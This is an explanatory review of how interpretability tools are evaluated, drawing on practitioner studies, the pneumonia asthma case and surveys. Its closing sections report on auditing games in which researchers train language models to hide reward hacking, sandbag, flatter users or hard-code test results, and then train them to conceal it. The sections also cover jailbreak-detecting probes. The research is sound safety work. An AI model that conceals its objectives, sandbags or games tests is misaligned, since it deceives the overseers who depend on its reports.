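The accessibility team had automatically collected a large set of icon screenshots, so its participant expected some duplicates. But the team had procedures to stop copies from ending up in both the training data and the test data. When the participant split the duplicates by dataset, a significant number were in both. The participant said they "were cheating learning on samples we test for".

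Say a test set has 1,000 icons, and the model saw 200 of them in training. If it classifies all 200 correctly and gets 80% of the other 800 right, it scores 84%, although it is only 80% accurate on new icons. A newcomer could have found the duplicates with the same chart, but wouldn't have known that the team thought it had prevented them.

The same participant found a group of test images that were all PNG files, while the training data contained only JPEG files. The model might do worse on PNG files as a result, and the participant wanted to check. The paper's abstract says that Symphony helped practitioners discover "blind spots in models", but here the participant had found a gap in the training data and a good reason to test the model.

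At Facebook, a data scientist whom the paper calls Carol noticed that some neurons did not activate at all and that texts with very different content produced similar activations. Neither is necessarily a fault. For example, two differently worded requests for a taxi should probably produce similar activations in a model that detects requests for transport. Bob and Dave, the two software engineers, had their own collections of test sentences for which they already knew the right answers. Such collections can show whether a model still handles familiar cases, but not what else is wrong with it.

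Some discoveries confirmed what practitioners already suspected or knew. The dataset team at Apple found labelling errors that it had suspected but never managed to verify. A Zeno participant was developing a model to detect which direction a person is speaking in, and already knew that it worked well up to three metres away but much worse at five. With Zeno, the participant found the same drop much more quickly, and saw from pictures of the sound signals that quieter recordings might be the cause.

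These results are useful, but some deserve more confidence than others. Anyone can verify that an image is in both datasets, but a pattern in a chart of activations takes more work to confirm, especially if the chart squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) warn that t-SNE, which ActiVis uses to plot inputs, can lead people to see structure that doesn't exist if it isn't tuned properly.

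### Did anyone change a model?

Carol thought that different training settings might improve her model and decided to change them, but Kahng and colleagues do not report what happened next. The best success story in their paper is a usage scenario that they wrote based on discussions with several people at Facebook. In it, a hypothetical user named Alice notices that many neurons are inactive, trains new versions of her model with different settings, and gets better results from some of them. Alice was not a participant, so her story shows only how the researchers hoped the tool would help.

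Removing the duplicates from the test data at Apple would give a truer measure of the model's accuracy but would not change the model. The Zeno paper reports no changes to any model, and Zeno has no functions for making them.

Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, all of which explained how the tool could lead to changes in a model or its data. In 15 of the papers, an expert took action after using the tool, such as changing the training data or the model's structure. In 12 others, only the papers' own authors did so, in examples they had designed. Nineteen papers described or measured the effect of an action, so more than 60% gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything.

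One reason for the lack of reported changes is that the sessions were short. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives curating training data and removing specific behaviours as examples of what developers might do with an interpretability tool. Both usually involve retraining a model and testing it again, which rarely fits into an hour that also includes an introduction to the tool. The researchers mostly stopped observing before participants could have changed much, so the lack of changes isn't evidence that the tools were useless.

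### The asthma rule

The best-known discovery in this field affected which model a team was prepared to use. It began with a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses the data with a newer method. The paper is a case report by people who built the models, not a study of how others used a tool.

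In the 1990s, the most accurate models for predicting death from pneumonia were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The team had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

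Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that at the next project meeting the team asked the doctors about a pattern in the data, in which patients with asthma died less often than other patients. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma noticed breathing problems sooner and got to a doctor faster, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

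Suppose that pneumonia kills 15% of asthma patients who receive ordinary care but only 5% of those who go straight to intensive care, and that it kills 11% of everyone else. If nearly all the asthma patients in the records went to intensive care, the records show a death rate of about 5% for asthma and 11% for the rest. A model trained on them learns that asthma is good for you. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients lose the care that made them low-risk, and their risk rises to at least 15%. (These figures are invented.)

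The team used logistic regression instead of the neural network. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing the coefficient for asthma. They could have corrected the pattern in the neural network too, but nobody knew what else in it might need fixing. Caruana and colleagues say that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the neural network certainly had as well. That is very plausible, but they could have tested it by changing the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the predictions. They were worried about problems nobody had thought of, though, which this test would not have revealed.

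Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with added terms for some pairs of features on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843, and it again had a curve that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. (Caruana's 2017 account mentions heart disease instead of lung disease.) The researchers suspected the same cause and proposed to remove or edit these curves if further investigation confirmed it.

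Deleting the asthma curve from a GAM takes little work. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so the deletion leaves the average risk score unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates this edit with a GAM-editing tool and calls it conservative, since asthma patients arguably deserve a higher score than average. The tool's developers made the edit as a demonstration, and the paper does not report a hospital repairing its own model.

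A researcher who prepared this dataset for a controlled study would probably not have listed the asthma rule as a problem for participants to find, because nobody planted it and the records contain no error. The pattern appears in both the training and test data, so a model that learns it scores better. A participant asked whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk would get full marks for answering "lowers".

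Whether the rule is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurance company wanting to predict deaths under existing treatment should keep the asthma effect, because it makes the predictions more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. An answer key based only on the data and the model would be the same in both cases.

A researcher could plant a similar pattern today because the asthma rule is now well known. But even after discovering that rule, the project's experts would have written an incomplete answer key, because they didn't know about chest pain and lung disease. The discovery also depended on doctors who could explain the rule. *Transparent AI* (2025), which draws lessons from interpretability projects in several fields, reports that success often depended more on process and communication than on technical work alone. A participant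 working alone in a notebook can't discuss findings with a project team.

### What a discovery leaves open

In the asthma case, reading a model revealed a dangerous pattern, but a table of death rates by recorded condition might have revealed it too. Nobody tested both methods on people who didn't already know about the pattern.

The Zeno study has the same weakness. The participant with the breast-cancer model found that the model did significantly worse on images of denser tissue, as human radiologists do. The paper says the participant could not find such failures with ordinary Python scripts, but those scripts had only calculated overall scores, such as the share of images classified correctly. For the Zeno session, the participant consulted medical-imaging researchers and added dozens of measurements from a specialised software library. A script that compared error rates using the same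 measurements might also have found the problem, though perhaps more slowly.

Subramonyam and Hullman call this kind of evidence an existence proof. One good example shows that a tool can help, but showing that it helps on average requires more cases and a baseline of what experts would do without it. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) cites ActiVis as an example of application-grounded evaluation with satisfactory results. The ActiVis sessions involved real users and their own models, but included none of the comparisons that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for.

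Researchers also can't count the flaws that participants missed. Someone who finds three faults in her own model may have found three out of four or three out of thirty. The result of the 2020 census study looks unimpressive because we know that four data scientists noticed the age flaw and seven missed it. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the accessibility team, whose data may contain worse problems than duplicates.

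Failures are also less likely to be published. A company that builds a tool nobody likes has little reason to write a paper about it. The papers that do appear usually contain one to three examples of the tool proving useful, and Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers rarely explain how the authors chose their examples. This matters because an example found in the first ten minutes is much better evidence than one found after a month of looking.

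Observation is much better than a controlled study at showing whether a tool fits the way people already work. The dataset team at Apple liked Symphony, but the main obstacle to using it directly was that it needed copies of the raw files, which were often too large to duplicate. Nobody would have discovered this with a supplied dataset, because it would have been small enough to load. Other teams at Apple had so much data that an early version took too long to load, so the developers changed it to show the data a page at a time. The participant who tested Zeno on a screenshot classifier could reuse existing code but wanted an easier set-up. Such details may decide whether people use a tool, and one good example is enough to show that a problem exists.

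### Developers who study their colleagues

Many observations of practitioners working on real models come from employees who study their own company's tools. These insiders can see confidential data, know the software and can find participants. They can also fix problems during the project, which outside researchers often can't. But people who spend a year building a tool want it to succeed, and they also choose the participants, run the sessions and decide which results to report.

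Bäuerle and colleagues tested Symphony with the three Apple teams that had helped decide what it should do during the design sessions, so it was likely to suit them. The researchers also loaded each team's data and selected suitable charts before the test session. A practitioner at another company would have to do this alone, and might give up before finding any duplicates.

Subramonyam and Hullman found the same overlap in several of the papers they reviewed, where a few experts advised on a tool's design and then evaluated the tool. In three papers, the authors served as expert participants in the research that shaped the tool. It was also not always clear whether authors had taken part in the case studies. This matters because a developer sitting beside a participant can unintentionally point to the right chart, and the participant then gets credit for the finding.

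Colleagues may also hold back criticism out of politeness, especially if they will see the developers again. Some at Apple still criticised Symphony. One participant didn't understand what its two-dimensional plot showed and said it needed an introduction, and the education team wanted to separate charts that Symphony linked together. None of these studies measured how much participants' relationship with the developers affected the results. The bias probably favours the tool, but it matters less for a finding anyone can check, such as a duplicated image, than for a remark that the tool is valuable.

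Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from a single company and may not apply to small teams or hobbyists. To address some of the other problems, developers could recruit people who had no part in the design and ask someone else to run the sessions. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers report how long users needed to learn a tool, what confused them, how much work it took to find the published examples, and how the model performed before and after any change. A company study could do all of this if the company allowed it.

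### Usage logs and longer observation

An hour of observation can't show whether people keep using a tool after the researchers leave. Logs can, and they also record how people use the tool when no researcher is present. Subramonyam and Hullman found usage statistics, such as page views for publicly released software, in only a few of the 52 papers they examined. Two papers on related kinds of tools show what logs can add.

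*Talaria* (2024) evaluates a tool that helps practitioners make models run more efficiently. Its logs show that more than 800 people uploaded over 3,600 models, an average of four or five each. These numbers are far larger than in any of the observation studies and are good evidence that people found the tool worth trying. The researchers also surveyed 26 practitioners and interviewed the seven most active users. But the most active users are the least likely to know why others stopped, so it would have been more useful to interview people who uploaded one model and never came back.

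*LLM Comparator* (2024) describes a tool for comparing the answers of two language models. The tool attracted more than 400 users at Google, who analysed over 1,000 comparisons. For some large teams, a link to it appears automatically when an evaluation finishes. This makes the user count harder to interpret, since people may click only because the link is there. A low count can also mislead, because a practitioner who finds a serious fault in one visit benefits more than someone who checks the charts every day without learning anything.

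Researchers need to follow the same people over time to connect tool use with results. Kahng and colleagues planned a longitudinal study of how ActiVis affected model training at Facebook, and the Zeno paper calls for longer studies in people's normal work. Five BMW analysts used AutobahnVis 2.0 for eight weeks, which shows that such a study is possible in a company. A training platform like Facebook's would be a good place to study interpretability tools this way, because it could record when someone opened the tool and how the next version of the model differed. Researchers would still have to ask the practitioner whether the tool had prompted the change.

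## Interviews and surveys about everyday use

Interviews and surveys avoid most of the access problems that make practitioners' work hard to observe. A practitioner who can't show an outsider her bank's loan records can still say which tool she used last week, why she used it and what went wrong. Interviews and surveys can also cover more workplaces. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) thought that observation would also have suited their questions, but they chose interviews to hear from people in a wider range of industries. They spoke to 22 practitioners from 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average, whereas the studies of ActiVis and Symphony each covered one company.

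Interviewers hear only what participants noticed, remember and are willing to mention. In the 2020 census study, for example, one data scientist checked a false age effect shown by SHAP against the same altered records. In an interview a month later, this person could have honestly reported that the result had checked out, and the interviewer would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Who is involved

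Hong and colleagues sort the people who work on interpretability into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design, train and test the model. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, know what the model ought to do and look for problems with it, though they may know little about machine learning. Consumers use the model's output, for example to treat patients or decide on loans. One person can have several roles.

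Most controlled studies have one person look at a chart, but the interviewees described much of their work as conversation. A doctor who worked on a model that predicts patients' deaths had feedback meetings about every three weeks. In heavily regulated industries such as banking, some builders and auditors wrote a document together before training began, explaining each feature and why using it posed no legal risk. A doctor told a data scientist who worked on intensive care that a list of the ten most influential features was little use. The doctor wanted to see the five things doctors always check.

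Many interviewees said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over understanding it themselves. One data scientist in finance gave his company's internal auditors plots and other material that they could pass on to their superiors. As the auditors came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom to choose which kinds of model to use. A tool that helps build this trust is valuable to the team even if it never reveals a fault, and a study that only counts faults would not measure that value.

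It is also a reason to worry. A few interviewees implied that simply including an explanation reassured people, because it showed that someone had been careful. The chess players who liked empty explanations suggest that even an explanation with no content might be enough to reassure people. Another interviewee, a design manager, warned that when enough colleagues trust an AI system, others tend to go along with them and build on it.

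Interviews are a good way to learn who takes part and what they want from a tool, since the participants were in the meetings. But participants can speak reliably only for themselves. None of the 22 people interviewed was an auditor by job title, so we have only the builders' account of what convinced the auditors. The auditors might have said that they never understood the plots and approved the models for other reasons. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear from every role and suggest checking their results by observation.

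### Why tools go unused

An interview can also reveal why someone doesn't use a tool, which a usage log can't. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) studied people who measure how language-model systems portray social groups. Some of the public tests and datasets for this purpose were not useful because they didn't measure what practitioners wanted to measure. Others were useful, but practical or institutional barriers kept people from using them.

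Many participants in the interviews by Hong and colleagues had tried LIME or SHAP but were often uneasy about them. One data scientist in finance found that LIME gave him very different results each time he ran it. LIME relies on randomly generated examples, so a new set can produce new scores. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he still wasn't sure they were good enough. His complaint about LIME is more useful than a general remark about trust because anyone can check it by running LIME twice on the same case.

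Other participants never got to judge the explanations because the software came from academic projects and was unreliable, they couldn't adapt it to their company's systems, or it couldn't handle their volume of data. These reports are believable because people can tell when a program won't load their files. They also match what researchers saw when teams at Apple tried Symphony.

Many participants also described comparing models as an essential part of their work. Practitioners try different settings, features, datasets and learning algorithms, and they compare a new version with the one already in use. Say that for one person, age adds 15 points to the old model's output and 9 to the new one's, while education's contribution rises from 21 to 27. If the average output hasn't changed, the two models make the same prediction for different reasons. A pair of SHAP charts shows these contributions,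 but the practitioner has to spot the differences herself, perhaps for thousands of people, and then decide whether they are an improvement.

In 2020, Hong and colleagues found very limited support in existing tools for comparing versions of a model, with Manifold the one notable exception. The later popularity of LLM Comparator at Google suggests that practitioners did need such support. The controlled studies that supplied practitioners with a model mostly gave each participant a single finished one, so they tested how well people read a chart but not how well they could choose between two versions.

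The head of a consulting company said that the most important features are usually banal, and that the interesting ones start at about fifth or sixth place. The weight-of-evidence study asked participants which aspects of an article had contributed most to a prediction. This was a fair test of whether they could read the chart, but an experienced practitioner may not be looking for the top contributors.

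Some of the problems participants described were outside the model. One lead data scientist recalled that a colleague said to reuse the parameters from last time, and the software around the model then behaved incorrectly. It was hard to work out whether the fault was in the model or the software, and to find the right person to fix it. Even an accurate chart of the model's curves might not help with this. Participants wanted better tools for tracing such faults after deployment and for finding problems in data before training.

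Others wanted help when a model contradicted common sense. A head of machine learning at an internet company used shape constraints, which are rules about how a feature may affect the output. For example, her team could guarantee that a higher grade average never lowered a student's score:

if a > b, then f(a) ≥ f(b),

where f is the curve for grades and everything else about the student stays the same. Such a guarantee is easy to explain to people who don't build models. But when a constraint made the model much less accurate, she had no good tool for finding out why the data disagreed with her.

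### Do different workplaces have the same problems?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues said they supplied a model partly because patterns are hard to find across settings. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) seem to have found such patterns easily. In their qualitative study, *From Discovery to Adoption*, 18 practitioners had varied tasks but faced nearly identical challenges with interpretability methods.

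However, all 18 worked with text at the same large technology company. They may well have shared software, training, approval procedures and colleagues, any of which could cause the same problems across different tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that challenges can stay the same when the task changes, but it can't show that they would stay the same at another company or for people working with X-rays.

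In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The participants worked in areas including driving, audio, face recognition and demand forecasting. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified papers and also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods.

| Study | People | Where they worked | Main difficulties |
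|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 22 | 20 companies in many industries | Communicating with people in other roles, fitting tools into existing systems, comparing models |
| *From Discovery to Adoption* | 18 | One large technology company | Formulating the problem, the social side of investigations, practices that differ between teams |
| Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues | 14 | 11 companies, mostly German | Communicating with non-technical people (10 of 14), no standard approach (7), understanding black-box models (6) |
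| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 | Mostly universities | Checking the quality of explanations (15 of 34), explaining results to end users (15), fitting explanations into workflows (13) |

Communication with other people comes up in some form in all four studies. The studies cover different employers, countries and data, so this is better evidence of a common problem than the agreement among 18 colleagues.

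It doesn't refute Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, though, because the shared problem is very broad. "Communicating with non-technical people" covers both a bank employee who has to justify a refused loan and an engineer who has to explain an algorithm to a car company's customers. People can have this problem in common without using the same charts or data. To find out how many of them misread a negative weight of evidence, researchers would still have to show everyone the same chart. Researchers can therefore use interviews to establish patterns in the obstacles people face, but not in how well they perform.

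The counts also need careful interpretation because Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues adapted their questions to each participant's answers. Seven of the 14 participants mentioned the lack of standard approaches. The other seven didn't necessarily disagree or have a standard approach, as they may not have thought of it. The interviewers also showed every participant slides about requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system has to do, just before the interview. The slides may have made participants think of missing standards, although the researchers worded their questions to avoid influencing the answers.

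Even counting who uses which tool is difficult. The paper reports that practitioners frequently use SHAP and LIME, but it identifies only about five participants who used SHAP and one who used LIME. A table lists two of the SHAP users as having "no standard practices". That may mean only that they had no fixed routine, but a reader who relied on the table would conclude that they used no tools.

The studies differ more in the reasons people gave for using explanations than in the obstacles they reported. Hong and colleagues found that a very large proportion of their participants named legal compliance as a main reason, but only 3 of the 34 respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave it as a goal. This is probably because eight of Hong and colleagues' 22 interviewees worked in banking, finance or healthcare, while 24 of the survey respondents were academics and only six worked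 in industry. Neither figure is a good estimate for practitioners in general.

### When people judge their own tools

Self-reports are much weaker evidence of whether a tool works. Seven of the participants interviewed by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues said that making a model more explainable often means accepting lower accuracy. SHAP can't have this effect because it leaves the model unchanged. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one can lower accuracy, but it doesn't always. On the census data, the GAM was slightly more accurate than LightGBM. Participants who worked on face recognition or driving may have had good reason to expect a larger loss. But the study reports only participants' opinions, with no measurements of accuracy before and after such a change, so we can't tell who had tested this and who was repeating common wisdom.

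People are also poor judges of what someone else understands. The doctor interviewed by Hong and colleagues was once reluctant to show explanations to medical staff, because they might think that changing an influential feature would change the patient's outcome. He later became confident that they wouldn't make this mistake. He may be right, since doctors know that lowering a fever doesn't cure the infection. But nobody tested the staff, and in the survey for *Interpreting Interpretability* very few participants could accurately describe what the charts' score axis meant.

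People's ratings of their own expertise aren't much more reliable. In a follow-up, Ashtari and colleagues showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would still benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods as they worked. This was a small sample from one company, but Naqvi and colleagues had a similar experience when almost everyone rated their own AI literacy highly.

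The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows that people can find a tool helpful without knowing how to check its explanations. Respondents described a recent project, which is a better basis for questions than their general habits. Of the 34, 15 said that the explanation method had helped significantly, 11 that it had helped moderately, and only one that it hadn't helped at all. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said that not knowing how to check the quality of explanations was a challenge, and at least seven of them must be among the 26 who found the method at least moderately helpful.

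These seven or more respondents may be right, since a chart can help someone notice a strange column even if she can't measure the chart's quality. But she might have given the same answer if the chart had misled her. Eight respondents had either not evaluated whether their explanations were correct or had assumed that they were. People chose methods more often because they were easy to use or well documented (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported them (10). Popularity also reassured several of the data scientists who missed faults in the census data.

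Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond to their survey. The study of representational harms probably had the opposite bias, toward practitioners who had struggled with public tests. Satisfaction in one group and frustration in the other may therefore partly reflect who volunteered. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine people from the main results and analysed them separately because they had used only models that can be read directly, and so had no post-hoc explanations to check. All nine said that their method had helped, seven of them significantly, but none had used a quantitative measure of correctness.

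Of the 34 practitioners, 12 used a quantitative metric. That count doesn't establish why the others didn't. The researchers write that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter in their work, but some may never have heard of the metrics or may have had no time to use them.

Interviewers would learn more by asking "What did you change after using the tool, and how did the model score before and after?" than by asking "Did the tool help?", because they could draw on events that someone may have recorded instead of relying on the practitioner's judgement. But the practitioner may have changed several things at once, so the scores may not show the tool's effect. Interviewers also can't learn what practitioners don't know themselves. The doctor who had become willing to show explanations wanted a way to find out whether they improved decisions. He had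 a model, he said, "but did it actually solve the business problem?"

### People who work on language models

There is still little evidence about people who use interpretability tools on language models. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues thought practitioners' views on explaining text-processing models were underexplored, so they interviewed people on the subject for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, far too few to compare with the 24 who had used feature attribution.

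For *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) asked machine-learning researchers about their workflows in a short survey and an interview with a Harvard doctoral candidate who specialises in the inner workings of neural networks. Survey respondents used TransformerLens and CircuitsVis, two software packages for examining language models. Davis concluded that existing tools were fragmented and offered too little support for studying individual neurons, and designed a prototype that shows how strongly neurons activate and how they contribute to the output.

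The chart of answers about the most valuable features in existing tools shows only two responses. Two researchers and an interview can give a designer ideas, but they can't show what most researchers need, and Davis had not yet tested the prototype with users. The doctoral candidate also worried that researchers might be reluctant to explore new tools. If so, a good tool could go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a survey of only its users would miss the people who could explain why.

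## Language models: planted behaviours and use inside AI companies

Surveys provide little evidence about how people use interpretability tools on language models. Most of the evidence comes from auditing games and from AI companies' descriptions of using the tools on their own models. In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a model to do something undesirable, and investigators try to find out what it is. As in the census studies with planted flaws, the researchers know the right answer. The companies' use of the tools, like the sessions at Facebook and Apple, is real work with no known right answer, but outsiders are even less able to check it.

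### Four teams look for a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They gave a finished model a hidden objective by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of giving better ones. They trained the model on synthetic documents, which are texts that researchers generate to teach a model something about itself. According to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective.

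One technique from this study is user persona sampling, in which the investigator formats the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when replying as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. Another is to drop the chat format and have the model continue a piece of text. Neither technique requires access to the model's activations, but both require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window allows.

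In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the teams used different techniques, which let researchers compare how well the techniques worked. But four teams are too few for much of a comparison, because a team may succeed through skill or luck rather than its tools. The researchers also can't retest the same teams with another tool, because the teams already know the answer.

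Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Investigators with black-box access, who could see only what the models wrote, failed to identify the sandbagging models. White-box access also lets investigators read or change the activations. (The term has nothing to do here with models that people can read directly, such as GAMs.)

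### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

To make such games repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Many of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or belong to its fellowship programme. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, which are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and read its activations.

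Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

The team planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models showed the behaviour when the researchers told them they were PRISM-4.

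Many models revealed their planted behaviour when asked directly, so the team gave them secrecy training. The milder version trained the models on answers with the revealing parts removed. The stricter version also used revealing answers that the researchers had marked as bad. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two kinds of secrecy training gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations of each target model under each of 13 conditions, for a total of more than 11,000, far more than a study of human practitioners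 could include.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
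| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, so that it has to continue from them. The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts for the technique and returns all the answers at once. Adding the helper raised each technique's score by around 20 points, a bigger difference than the choice of technique made.

White-box tools did less well. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stricter secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by three to four points.

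Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which was biased against regulating AI. With chat alone, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, two of the prompting tools with helpers succeeded 15 of 16 times. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools, so the sparse autoencoder's result may be better than it would be on a new model.

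### Useful evidence and wrong answers

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the investigator, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it had that tool and no helper. When it used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

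Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. This made them better at finding some behaviours and worse at finding others. They found the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

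Honesty steering did the most harm. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. Researchers get the honesty pattern by subtracting the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones. The steered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator wasted its time on these.

Even when a tool turned up relevant evidence, investigators could fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label identified the right subject but not the cheating, and the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code. Some of the data scientists in the census study made a similar mistake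 with the spike at age 38.

However, an AI investigator is only a stand-in for a person, and Haiku 4.5 may have been a weak one. Anthropic has since released much more capable models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that packaging may matter less as investigators improve.

The scoring was also generous. An investigator that listed nine invented faults and one real one got full marks, whereas a practitioner would have to follow up all ten. The investigator also knew there was something to find. All 56 targets had planted behaviours, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none.

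### Do planted behaviours resemble ordinary ones?

Sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (such as cheating on tests) are realistic faults. Barez and colleagues attribute both mainly to post-training, the stage of ordinary training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. AuditBench is unrealistic in how its models acquired their faults.

The most successful tool was text completion with a helper, which has the model continue pieces of text. It found the behaviour in about 85% of investigations of models trained on documents, but the overall figures imply that it succeeded in only about 31% of those on models trained on conversations. The tool may have worked so well on models trained on documents partly because it made them reproduce the kind of text that had taught them the behaviour. Ordinary models don't learn to flatter people by reading 40,000 reports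 about their own flattery, so the 85% figure may overstate how well the tool would work on them.

Fine-tuning on a single behaviour may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually from many kinds of training data might be spread more widely and harder to find.

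The secrecy training could have the opposite effect, because developers don't normally train a model to hide its faults, and an ordinary fault might come to light as soon as someone asks about it. But researchers also worry about future models that conceal their aims without such training, and an auditing game wouldn't be much of a test if the model readily disclosed its planted behaviour when asked. Nobody knows which of the four training methods produces behaviour most like a fault in a future model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

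The answer key is incomplete too. Llama had quirks of its own before the researchers planted any, and the researchers didn't remove them. An investigator that found one of these would get no credit, even though the problem was real.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether they were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a language model whose weights Google publishes. A harmful prompt still counted as harmful if the model complied because of a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's safety training.

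The simpler method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > t.

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w₁ to w_d from labelled examples. The other method replaced the activations with features from a sparse autoencoder and used only a few of them. The team thought this restriction might help with unfamiliar prompts. If harmful prompts in the training data end in brackets more often, a probe with thousands of inputs can learn to detect brackets, while a classifier with a handful of meaningful features has fewer ways to do so.

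The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat a passage in capitals.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About twenty features could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

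Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so the researchers made artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

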